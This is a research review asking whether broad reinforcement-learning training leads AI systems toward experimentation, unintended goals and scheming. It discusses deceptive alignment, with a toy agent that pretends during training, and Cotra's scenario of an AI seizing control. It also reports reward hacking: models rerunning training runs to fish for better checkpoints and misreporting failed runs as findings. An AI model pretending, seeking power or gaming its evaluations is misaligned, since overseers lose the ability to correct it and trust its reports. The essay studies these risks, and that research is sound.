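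The bandit agents, which Hubinger and colleagues thought closest to being optimizers, raise a similar difficulty. Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and others later found that such agents compute in much the same way as ideal agents that update their beliefs. Updating beliefs about slot machines is a form of learning, but it isn't necessarily a search through plans.

The revised version of Ngo's paper cites small networks that learned to plan and could solve harder problems than those they had trained on. In a simple car-racing game, a network learned to predict the results of its actions without being trained to. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say their argument doesn't depend on how far existing networks have internal goals, only on such goals becoming much more common. This part of the argument is therefore a forecast. It is reasonable, because planning is an efficient way to handle long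 tasks, but the game experiments did little to test it.

### Do agents pursue reward?

Some versions of the argument assume that a trained agent will want reward. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. If people reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. Turner argues that the usual methods of reinforcement learning don't tend to produce such agents. Reward arrives after the agent has acted and strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those computations need not involve any thought of reward.

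The game experiments fit Turner's account quite well. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the end wall earned no reward for it. The part of the 2021 XLand network that chose actions never received the reward signal, so it would have had difficulty learning to value the signal itself.

Turner's argument weakens the case for one of the two routes by which Cotra's Alex comes to seek control. On that route, Alex keeps maximising reward after Magma deploys it, and eventually gets the most reward by seizing the computers that record it. On the other route, training leaves Alex with some other mixture of motives, which it can still pursue better if people can't switch it off or retrain it. Turner's argument doesn't affect this second route and, if anything, makes it harder to predict from the reward alone what a system will want.

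Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents, is one such method. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a system that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. Models that cheat, for instance by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test, are a less clear case. Such a model has found an unintended solution to its task, which it could do whether or not reward is its goal.

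### Goals that training did not intend

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to red things instead, and would then ignore a blue door. Two years later, Langosco and colleagues showed similar behaviour in a real agent, trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Of all the results on game-playing agents, this most directly supports the argument that an agent can learn a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue.

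Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both found that varying the coin's position during training reduced the problem in that game. An optimist could conclude that more varied training removes unintended goals by removing the coincidences that cause them.

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In a complicated environment, working out how each action affects the true objective takes a lot of computation, so a network may do better by directly pursuing simpler goals that usually go with it. They compare this to human evolution, which produced people who care about food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. More complicated environments also contain more of these stand-in goals for a network to learn.

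Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that some coincidences hold in almost every task. Many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training on more of them could reinforce this as a goal in itself, even as it removed coincidences peculiar to one task. An agent with this goal would be seeking power for its own sake, the second of the possibilities Ngo described in 2020.

The agents that kept collecting keys and shields they no longer needed are tiny examples of power-seeking. Shah and colleagues' agents mostly avoided this when their training included time without monsters. This suggests that training has to include situations where extra resources are useless, and that adding more tasks won't help if resources are useful in all of them.

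The revised version of Ngo's paper also cites a mathematical argument by Turner and others that power is useful for most goals. They define the power of a situation as its average value over a wide range of possible goals. In a wide class of environments, the best policies for randomly chosen goals tend to move towards situations with more power. Suppose a corridor ends in two doors that lock behind whoever goes through, with one room behind the left door and three behind the right. If each room is equally likely to be the goal, going right is best for three of the four possible goals. This result is about the best policies for random goals, however. Training doesn't choose goals at random, so it could produce an agent that goes left.

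Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much stronger claim, that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence, and don't offer a theory that data could refute. The game results give the claim little support. The unintended goals that agents learned were all closely correlated with the reward, such as reaching the end of the level, the usual corner of the maze, or an object of the right colour. Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences from the agents' training history. These were small networks with simple goals, and the unintended goals of a more capable system could be harder to predict.

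### Goals that outlast the episode

Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the current episode, because a system without one has no reason to sacrifice anything for later. CoinRun is not evidence that agents learn such goals, since its agent's goal of running to the end of the level can be achieved within seconds.

It is hard to see how a goal that extends beyond one episode would arise when training counts reward only within an episode, as it does for Cotra's Alex. Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions are unclear, but they think the most likely cause is a training setup that encourages such goals, for example one where actions have permanent consequences and the system has to plan across episodes.

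Ngo, Chan and Mindermann rely more on generalization. They expect systems to learn goals that apply to longer periods, larger scales and unfamiliar situations, partly because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Their main example is InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They also cite networks that can solve longer problems than they trained on. In both cases a network applied a familiar aim more widely, which falls well short of caring about what happens after the task is over.

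Of the agents trained on many games, the Adaptive Agent gives the closest thing to a test of whether rewarding an agent for looking ahead makes it do so. Training counted rewards in later trials, so the agent could have gained by giving up some early reward to collect information, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The heavy discounting of later rewards may explain this, in which case the same would apply to any system trained with similar settings.

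### Why a system might pretend

Hubinger and colleagues call pretence of this kind "deceptive alignment" and give three conditions for it. The system must have an objective that extends across changes to its weights, it must know that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that is, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

In one illustration, training rewards an agent in a small grid for going to corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two.

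| What the agent does | Visits to B |
|---|---:|
| Goes to B in the first episode, and training then changes its objective to A | 1 |
| Goes to A in the first two episodes, then to B in the last three | 3 |

An agent that cares about all five episodes does better by pretending, while one that cares only about the current episode goes to B at once, and training corrects it.

*Scheming AIs* distinguishes "training gamers" from schemers. Training gamers understand the process that is training them and aim for reward on the episode. Schemers do the same, but only to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. Because schemers try to score well, they may behave badly even during training if the training signal is faulty.

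Cotra's Alex "plays the training game" because people judge imperfectly. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by hiding the fact. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the way they mark essays.

No agent trained on many games has been shown to understand its own training in this way. The CoinRun agent saw only the screen, and the XLand agents saw a picture, their own movements and a goal. Cotra describes a scale of what she calls situational awareness, which runs from video game characters, through mice and dogs, to schoolchildren and beyond. These agents belong near the bottom. SIMA 2 may belong higher, because the Gemini model it is based on was trained on a great deal of text, but its game tests didn't measure this.

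The CoinRun agent's failure also looks quite different from scheming. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it during testing and scored badly. A schemer with the same unintended goal would have collected the coin in any test it recognised as one. The experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal and that the usual test reveals it, but scheming would make that test unreliable.

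Cotra expects Alex to understand its situation mostly because of its work, not the variety of its games. Alex works with people, reads about machine learning, and does research on models like itself. Its trainers would probably also tell it what it is, because that makes it a better assistant. The revised version of Ngo's paper reports a small test of GPT-4 in support. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of ten news articles could have been in its pretraining data, and it got all ten right. When they removed the dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers.

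### Counting possible goals

*Scheming AIs* gives a reason to think that a system that understands its training might scheme. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, whatever the system wants the power for, so a very wide variety of goals would lead a system to perform well for that reason. Far fewer goals would lead it to perform well without scheming. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of this reasoning: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys.

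Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A similar count would predict that neural networks always overfit, because there are far more ways to fit the training data and fail on new data than to succeed on both. But in CoinRun, with enough training levels, the larger network did almost as well on new levels, although countless other settings of its weights would have worked on the training levels and failed elsewhere. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because so few of the possible ones work. Both arguments wrongly assume a random choice, of goals by training or of proteins by evolution.

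The objection is good against a bare count, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. The comparison with overfitting benefits from hindsight, since researchers already know how much data prevents it. The same network did overfit badly when trained on only 100 levels. Overfitting is also easy to detect by testing on new levels, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised.

In the moved-coin experiment, the agents consistently learned to run right, probably because that was easier than looking for a coin, so the number of possible goals did not determine what they learned. But nothing in the original levels favoured the intended goal either. Langosco and colleagues could fix this because they knew what kind of level would reveal the agent's goal, and because the agent couldn't pretend to have a different one. A schemer would try to score well on every training level whatever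 its goal, so rewarding it would do little to change that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues list considerations on both sides of whether training would more easily find a system that has adopted its trainers' objective or one that only pretends to. Pretending takes extra computation, because the system has to work out what its trainers want and watch for a chance to stop. On the other hand, a system that has adopted the objective must store all of it in its weights, while one that pretends can store a simple goal of its own and infer the rest from its surroundings. A system might also learn what its trainers want faster than training can change the system's own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and nobody has measured any of these effects in the game-playing agents.

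Cotra also considers whether Alex might turn out to be benevolent. A drive to help people would have earned reward early in training, which makes it more likely than a random goal. But many other drives, such as finishing tasks quickly, would also have earned reward, and by the end of training all of them could produce the same behaviour. Cotra concludes that benevolence is possible but would be strange to expect by default.

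Better behaviour after further training could therefore mean that the system has improved or that it has become more careful. If Magma caught Alex in a failed attempt to gain control and punished it, Alex might learn not to try or to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra expects people on both sides to point to the same evidence for years. Giving a model a real chance to take over is impractical and unsafe, and a capable model might recognise a staged one.

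The earlier steps are easier to test. For example, researchers can test whether a system behaves differently when it believes its answers will be used to train it. That test only makes sense for a system that can hold such a belief, which is one reason researchers turned from game-playing agents to language models.

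## Evidence from language models trained with reinforcement learning on many tasks

A language-model agent reads its task as text, writes out its reasoning and then writes an action, such as a search query or a move in a game. The environment replies in text, and the exchange continues until the agent finishes or runs out of turns. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train such agents in simulated shops, households and word games. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 publications on training environments and found that the field had split between work that builds on what language models already know and work that trains agents to generalize within a particular domain.

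Language-model agents differ from earlier reinforcement-learning agents in what they know at the start, how they choose actions, what they remember and who scores them. Each difference could change how much breadth of training matters.

### Why breadth might matter differently

An agent that starts from random weights will learn to try a second key only if its training tasks reward doing so. A language model has already been trained on many accounts of people trying one key after another, so training on many tasks should matter less for producing the habit. It may still be needed to make the model use the habit where text is little help, as in the commercial games that Gemini played badly before DeepMind trained it on gameplay.

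Reasoning in words should also reduce the variety of tasks needed in training. XLand agents could carry a skill from one task to another because the tasks shared controls and physics. A guessing game and a task set in a shop share neither, but a model can write "rule out what has already failed" in both, and it is useful advice in each. A few tasks might therefore teach a language model a habit that game-playing agents would need thousands of tasks to learn.

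The Adaptive Agent needed training on repeated attempts at the same task to learn to use its memory. A language model's context already contains every earlier action and reply, and the model has learned to use earlier text by predicting what comes next. A wide range of training tasks should therefore matter less for this skill too, although a model with a record of its past failures may still use it poorly.

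Training on many tasks probably matters more for language-model agents because their rewards are less reliable. XLand's simulator calculated whether a purple sphere was near a yellow one, and the agent could not change the definition of "near". A language-model agent's reward often comes from a test or from another model acting as judge, and the agent can exploit their mistakes. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent asks questions to identify a secret city. GPT-4o-mini played the host and was told never to reveal the answer. When the agent wrongly guessed Santiago de Cuba, the host replied that the city was Camaguey, and a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, meant to catch such errors, missed it. The researchers checked 200 supposedly successful attempts by hand and found three like this.

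If only one environment has such a flaw, the others give the agent no reason to rely on it. If the same flawed judge scores hundreds of environments, adding more will not discourage the agent from exploiting the flaw, just as adding CoinRun levels did not help while the coin stayed at the end. The judges would have to vary too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression from using the model and from other people's reactions, and it doesn't show that training with AI graders caused the problem.

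### Slot machines in 2024

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems without any further training. In the main version, the model chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The researchers described the problem in the prompt and added the result of each press.

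They wrote 32 versions of the prompt by combining five two-way choices. The prompt could describe buttons or advertisements, and it could mention or omit the need to balance exploring with exploiting. It could list every past result or give the average for each option. It could call for a single option or a probability for each, and for step-by-step reasoning or an immediate answer.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it in more than 60% of runs, each 500 presses long. The greedy rule fails in a similar way. If it starts by pressing each button once, and the best button fails while any other pays out, the best button's average stays at zero and the rule never presses it again. The probability of this is

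$$0.4 \times \left(1 - 0.6^4\right) \approx 0.35$$

Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often and never narrowing the choice.

The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and step-by-step reasoning. Over 200 presses, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed when a full list of past results replaced the summary. The list contained everything needed to work out each button's average, so the difficulty was in using the results.

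These models are long out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and is better at exploring unfamiliar environments. OpenAI credits its investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so these results don't show what training on many tasks contributed.

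### Training on guessing games

To teach exploration directly, Tajwar and colleagues built ten groups of text tasks in which the agent has to gather information before it can succeed. Some are games, including twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship and Minesweeper. In others the agent solves a murder mystery, handles a customer's problem or works out the hidden rule that changes a row of ones and zeros. The tenth is a bandit problem in which the agent has 20 presses to find the best button.

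They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and had it attempt each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind. A setting that makes the model's choices more random produced a range of strategies. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its own successes, and after that to prefer its best attempt at a task over a worse one. For an attempt $h$ with actions $a_t$, let

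$$S(h) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{:t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_{:t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy from before this stage, and $h_{:t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. The sum is positive if training has made the attempt's actions more likely. Training increases

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[S(h^w) - S(h^l)\right]\right)$$

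where $h^w$ is the better attempt, $h^l$ is the worse one, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Only the agent's actions count, so the model isn't trained to produce the environment's replies. This is a cheaper substitute for the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps generating new attempts as it improves.

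After training on all ten groups, the model did better on every one. Its success rate rose by an average of 47% relative to the original, a gain that would take a model from 40% to about 59%. The trained model also needed fewer turns, so it was probably asking more informative questions.

The more important test left one group of tasks out of training at a time. A model trained on the other nine groups, none of which included bandits, improved its success on the bandit problem from 42.25% to 62.25%. The test set has only one bandit problem, but the models also improved on other left-out groups, though barely on Mastermind. This is better evidence of a general habit than improvement on a new maze or a new arrangement of cubes, because Battleship and a murder mystery have almost nothing in common except that the player has to find something out.

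Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether any training on long conversations would have had the same effect. They fine-tuned the original model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, and it got worse at every group of tasks. The content of the training therefore mattered, probably because the tasks required the model to gather information.

However, the left-out tests always trained on nine groups, so they don't show whether three groups would have done as well. Tajwar and colleagues expect more groups to bring further gains but did not vary the number. They also did not measure how often the model repeated a guess that the feedback had already ruled out, which would measure experimentation more directly than success or speed.

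The researchers did test how the choice of tasks affects learning, which had mattered a great deal in XLand. They scored each secret word in twenty questions by dividing the standard deviation of the number of turns by its mean. A word on which the agent always runs out of turns scores zero, because every attempt takes the same number of turns. A word that takes 6 turns in half the attempts and 14 in the other half scores 0.4 (a standard deviation of 4 divided by a mean of 10), and the model can learn from the difference between attempts. The researchers sorted the words into easy, medium and hard groups, and a bandit algorithm directed training to the groups with the highest scores. After three rounds, the success rate was only 1.4% higher than with words chosen at random. Unlike an untrained XLand agent, a language model can already win some games of twenty questions, so randomly chosen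 tasks are less likely to be useless.

Training on these games neither improved nor damaged the model's other reasoning abilities. Its score went from 24.6 to 25.3 on a set of hard maths problems and from 46.7 to 46.2 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, both negligible changes. SIMA 2, by contrast, lost a sizeable share of its maths and science scores when it learned to press keys.

### From one environment to another

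Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment and tested them in four others. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes *Minecraft* items, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores described in text. BabyAI is a small grid world. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion weights, on a scale from 0 to 100.

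| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---:|---:|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |

The average gain elsewhere was 3.44 points, or 3.32 for a smaller model with 3 billion weights. Language models can therefore specialise almost as narrowly as agents trained from scratch, despite what they learned from text. Tajwar and colleagues' model gained 20 points on an unfamiliar task after training on nine groups, and this broader training might explain the gain. But all their tasks involved gathering information, while Xi and colleagues' environments also require following rules and finishing chores, so the two studies differ in more than the number of tasks.

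Some specific habits did carry over, although the averages don't show them. The model trained on SearchQA scored 47.07 in WebShop, up from 28.59. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, which returned irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the important details and was better at picking information out of long pages. This habit is fairly general, though the two environments are similar because both rely on a search box.

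Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI shows the agent a list of available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on this list and could not produce valid actions without it. This dependence was an unintended result of training, and it did no harm until the agent moved to an environment without a list. The failure resembles that of the CoinRun agent, which also relied on something always present in training, although the BabyAI agent lost a skill rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

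The explanation is plausible, but Xi and colleagues based it on the agents' behaviour, not on an experiment. The smaller model's results don't fit it well. After BabyAI training, its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. Hiding the list during some of the BabyAI training, or adding a list to WebShop, would test whether the list was responsible.

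### Adding more environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that language agents fail when the rules change mainly because they were trained in a narrow, fixed set of environments. It claims that more data from the same environments will not solve the problem, and that progress depends on a supply of new ones with different tools, rules and ways of responding. The results for BabyAI fit this explanation, but the evidence that adding environments solves the problem is more mixed.

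Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment, then in a second, and tested it in the remaining three. Training in BabyAI after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.30 to 23.0, so a second environment can undo some of the benefit of the first. All three agents that started with TextCraft got worse at ALFWorld. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft than agents that trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that the better order runs from easy to hard, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA very little.

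These results can't isolate the effect of breadth, because two environments are few and adding the second also meant more training. Xi and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of all five environments. It did well in each of them, but there was no unseen environment left to test it on.

*EnvFactory* (2026) covers a larger range. Its developers trained models of three sizes to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments, then tested them on tool-use tasks that take several turns. Models of every size did better with more environments. The gain was larger from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, as would be expected because the second increase is smaller. The developers also suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. They used supervised training followed by reinforcement learning each time, but a larger set of environments also supplies more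 tasks, which could explain some of the gain.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The other trained on a smaller but more varied set of 20,000 artificial problems, spread across four kinds of exercise called induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing. The second copy did better on maths problems, which neither had trained on. On the programming test, it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

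More data can't explain that advantage, because the second copy trained on fewer problems. But the problems differed in source as well as variety, so the artificial ones might simply have been better training problems. The gain over ten attempts suggests that the model's attempts had become more varied, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from nine more tries. The attempts are separate and the model doesn't see which earlier ones failed, so the gain isn't a sign of experimentation.

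The best-controlled comparison of training breadth is still Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with small training games, which held the amount of training fixed. But those games reward quick aiming and movement much more than working out hidden rules.

An agent may also learn more from a single environment if it is trained to predict the consequences of its actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights in ALFWorld alone, either with ordinary reinforcement learning or with the added task of predicting how the environment would respond. Both versions scored low in WebShop, which was new to them, but the model succeeded in 10.8% of tasks with the added prediction task and 5.7% without it.

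When the researchers replaced the correct consequences with random ones in a separate test, the gain disappeared in both ALFWorld (69.8%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary training) and WebShop. The benefit therefore came from learning what actions do, not just from having an additional training task. Learning to predict the results of actions is close to what experimentation requires, though a model can learn it from a single set of rules without ever practising on hidden rules.

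### After a failed attempt

Xi and colleagues describe a case in which training environments affected how agents persisted after failing. Two agents search for the answer to the same question, and both fail at first. The one trained in SearchQA makes its queries more specific, gets better results and recovers. The one trained in ALFWorld keeps sending almost identical queries, gets the same replies and fails.

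ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." to every invalid action. An agent trained there gets little practice in using a failure to choose its next attempt, because the reply gives no information about how to improve. That may be why the agent didn't learn to refine its queries, but this is only one example and doesn't show how often either agent behaved this way.

Xi and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved what the researchers call confirmation bias, where the agent was overconfident and didn't check its work against the environment's replies. In SearchQA, guessing or making things up accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. Reinforcement learning had raised the agents' scores without teaching them to check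 their work reliably.

Training also shortened the agents' attempts. The smaller model's average in BabyAI fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19 after training on the easier tasks there. Xi and colleagues interpret this as more efficient exploration. It could also mean that the agent, like those trained on Procgen, had learned the rules and no longer needed to explore. A short attempt is good evidence of skilled experimentation only when the agent still has something to find out, as in twenty questions.

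Current models are far more capable, and they do very well in some games that require repeated attempts. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in Epoch's tests of open-ended research, models showed serious weaknesses in experimentation and persistence.

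*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding. A good experimenter would have suspected its own settings, raised the limit and run the test again.

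Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. GPT-6 Astra's failure to question its own settings contrasts with the results on guessing games, where training made a model better at using one answer to choose the next question. In a guessing game, the player gets a quick, reliable reply every turn and keeps playing until it finds the answer or runs out of turns. Research has neither feature, since a flawed result can look like a finding and nothing in the task forces the model to try again. A habit learned where failure is obvious may therefore not appear where the agent has to notice the failure itself.

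*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a longer test, in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training models. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved with a method neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's legitimate result reached 15% of that improvement. Fable 5 made no improvement.

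When their ideas failed, both models repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The models' transcripts showed that they recognised this effect. Owen and Bye call the repeated runs probable reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task was for, but say it is unclear how far it was deliberate cheating.

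In one sense the models made a lot of effort in the face of failure, but they weren't persistent as defined earlier, because they stopped trying new ways to reach the goal they had been given. Counting hours worked or attempts made would not have shown the difference.

A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during its training and tried to reproduce it. It gave up after several negative experiments, although it had good reason to think the method worked. The experiments more likely failed because of a mistake in carrying out the method than because the method was wrong, and more patient testing might have found the mistake. GPT-6 Astra also drew on its memory of the method and got further, but still fell short of the original result.

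Epoch's tests show that current models still have trouble continuing a task by trying new approaches when the task is long and the feedback is slow or noisy. They don't show whether broader training would help, because none of them compares versions of a model trained on more or fewer environments.

### Drawn out or taught

When a language model experiments after reinforcement learning, the training may have taught it to experiment, or may only have made it use an ability from pretraining more often. In the 2024 bandit experiments, the ability was clearly already there, because a better prompt got GPT-4 to explore well without changing its weights.

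Tajwar and colleagues' method mostly works by making existing behaviour more frequent, because the model learns from its own attempts. It can't learn from a task it never solves. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a task in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 20 attempts and 63% in 100. The model succeeded at least once on 95.8% of the secret cities but on only 38.9% of the Mastermind codes, even with 100 attempts at each. Tajwar and colleagues say the method would work less well with a weaker starting model. Ordinary reinforcement learning has much the same limit, because an update that compares attempts provides no learning signal when they all earn the same reward.

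The instructions for Wordle and Mastermind already told the model to use feedback from earlier guesses and choose the next one strategically. The model still improved with training, so that advice alone does not explain the gains. A more careful prompt might have closed part of the gap, as it did for GPT-4 on the bandits. To find out, researchers would have to compare the trained model with the original, using the best prompt they could find for each.

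The dependence on a list of actions in BabyAI looks more like something that reinforcement learning taught. The untrained model did better in WebShop without a list, so training had removed an existing ability. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning taught the habit of refining search queries. Any model trained on text has been exposed to examples of people rephrasing searches, and the untrained model sometimes succeeded in SearchQA, so training there may only have made it refine its queries more consistently. The agent trained in ALFWorld had been pretrained on the same text but did not refine its queries, which shows that exposure to a strategy in text is not enough to make a model use it.

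The distinction between strengthening existing behaviours and producing new ones is partly one of degree. Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of attempts, and checking helps it succeed. Reinforcement learning could raise this to 50%. The model would then often be in situations it had almost never reached before, such as having found an error and needing to repair it, and training could reward whatever it did next. After many rounds, the model might work in a way it never would have at the start, even though every step built on something it already did occasionally.

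Pretraining also supplies unwelcome behaviour for reinforcement learning to build on. Human text describes cheating and pretence, and if either earns reward from a fallible judge, training will make it more frequent in the same way. A language model therefore wouldn't have to invent pretence, which removes one obstacle in the argument about scheming, but it would still need a lasting goal that gave it a reason to pretend.
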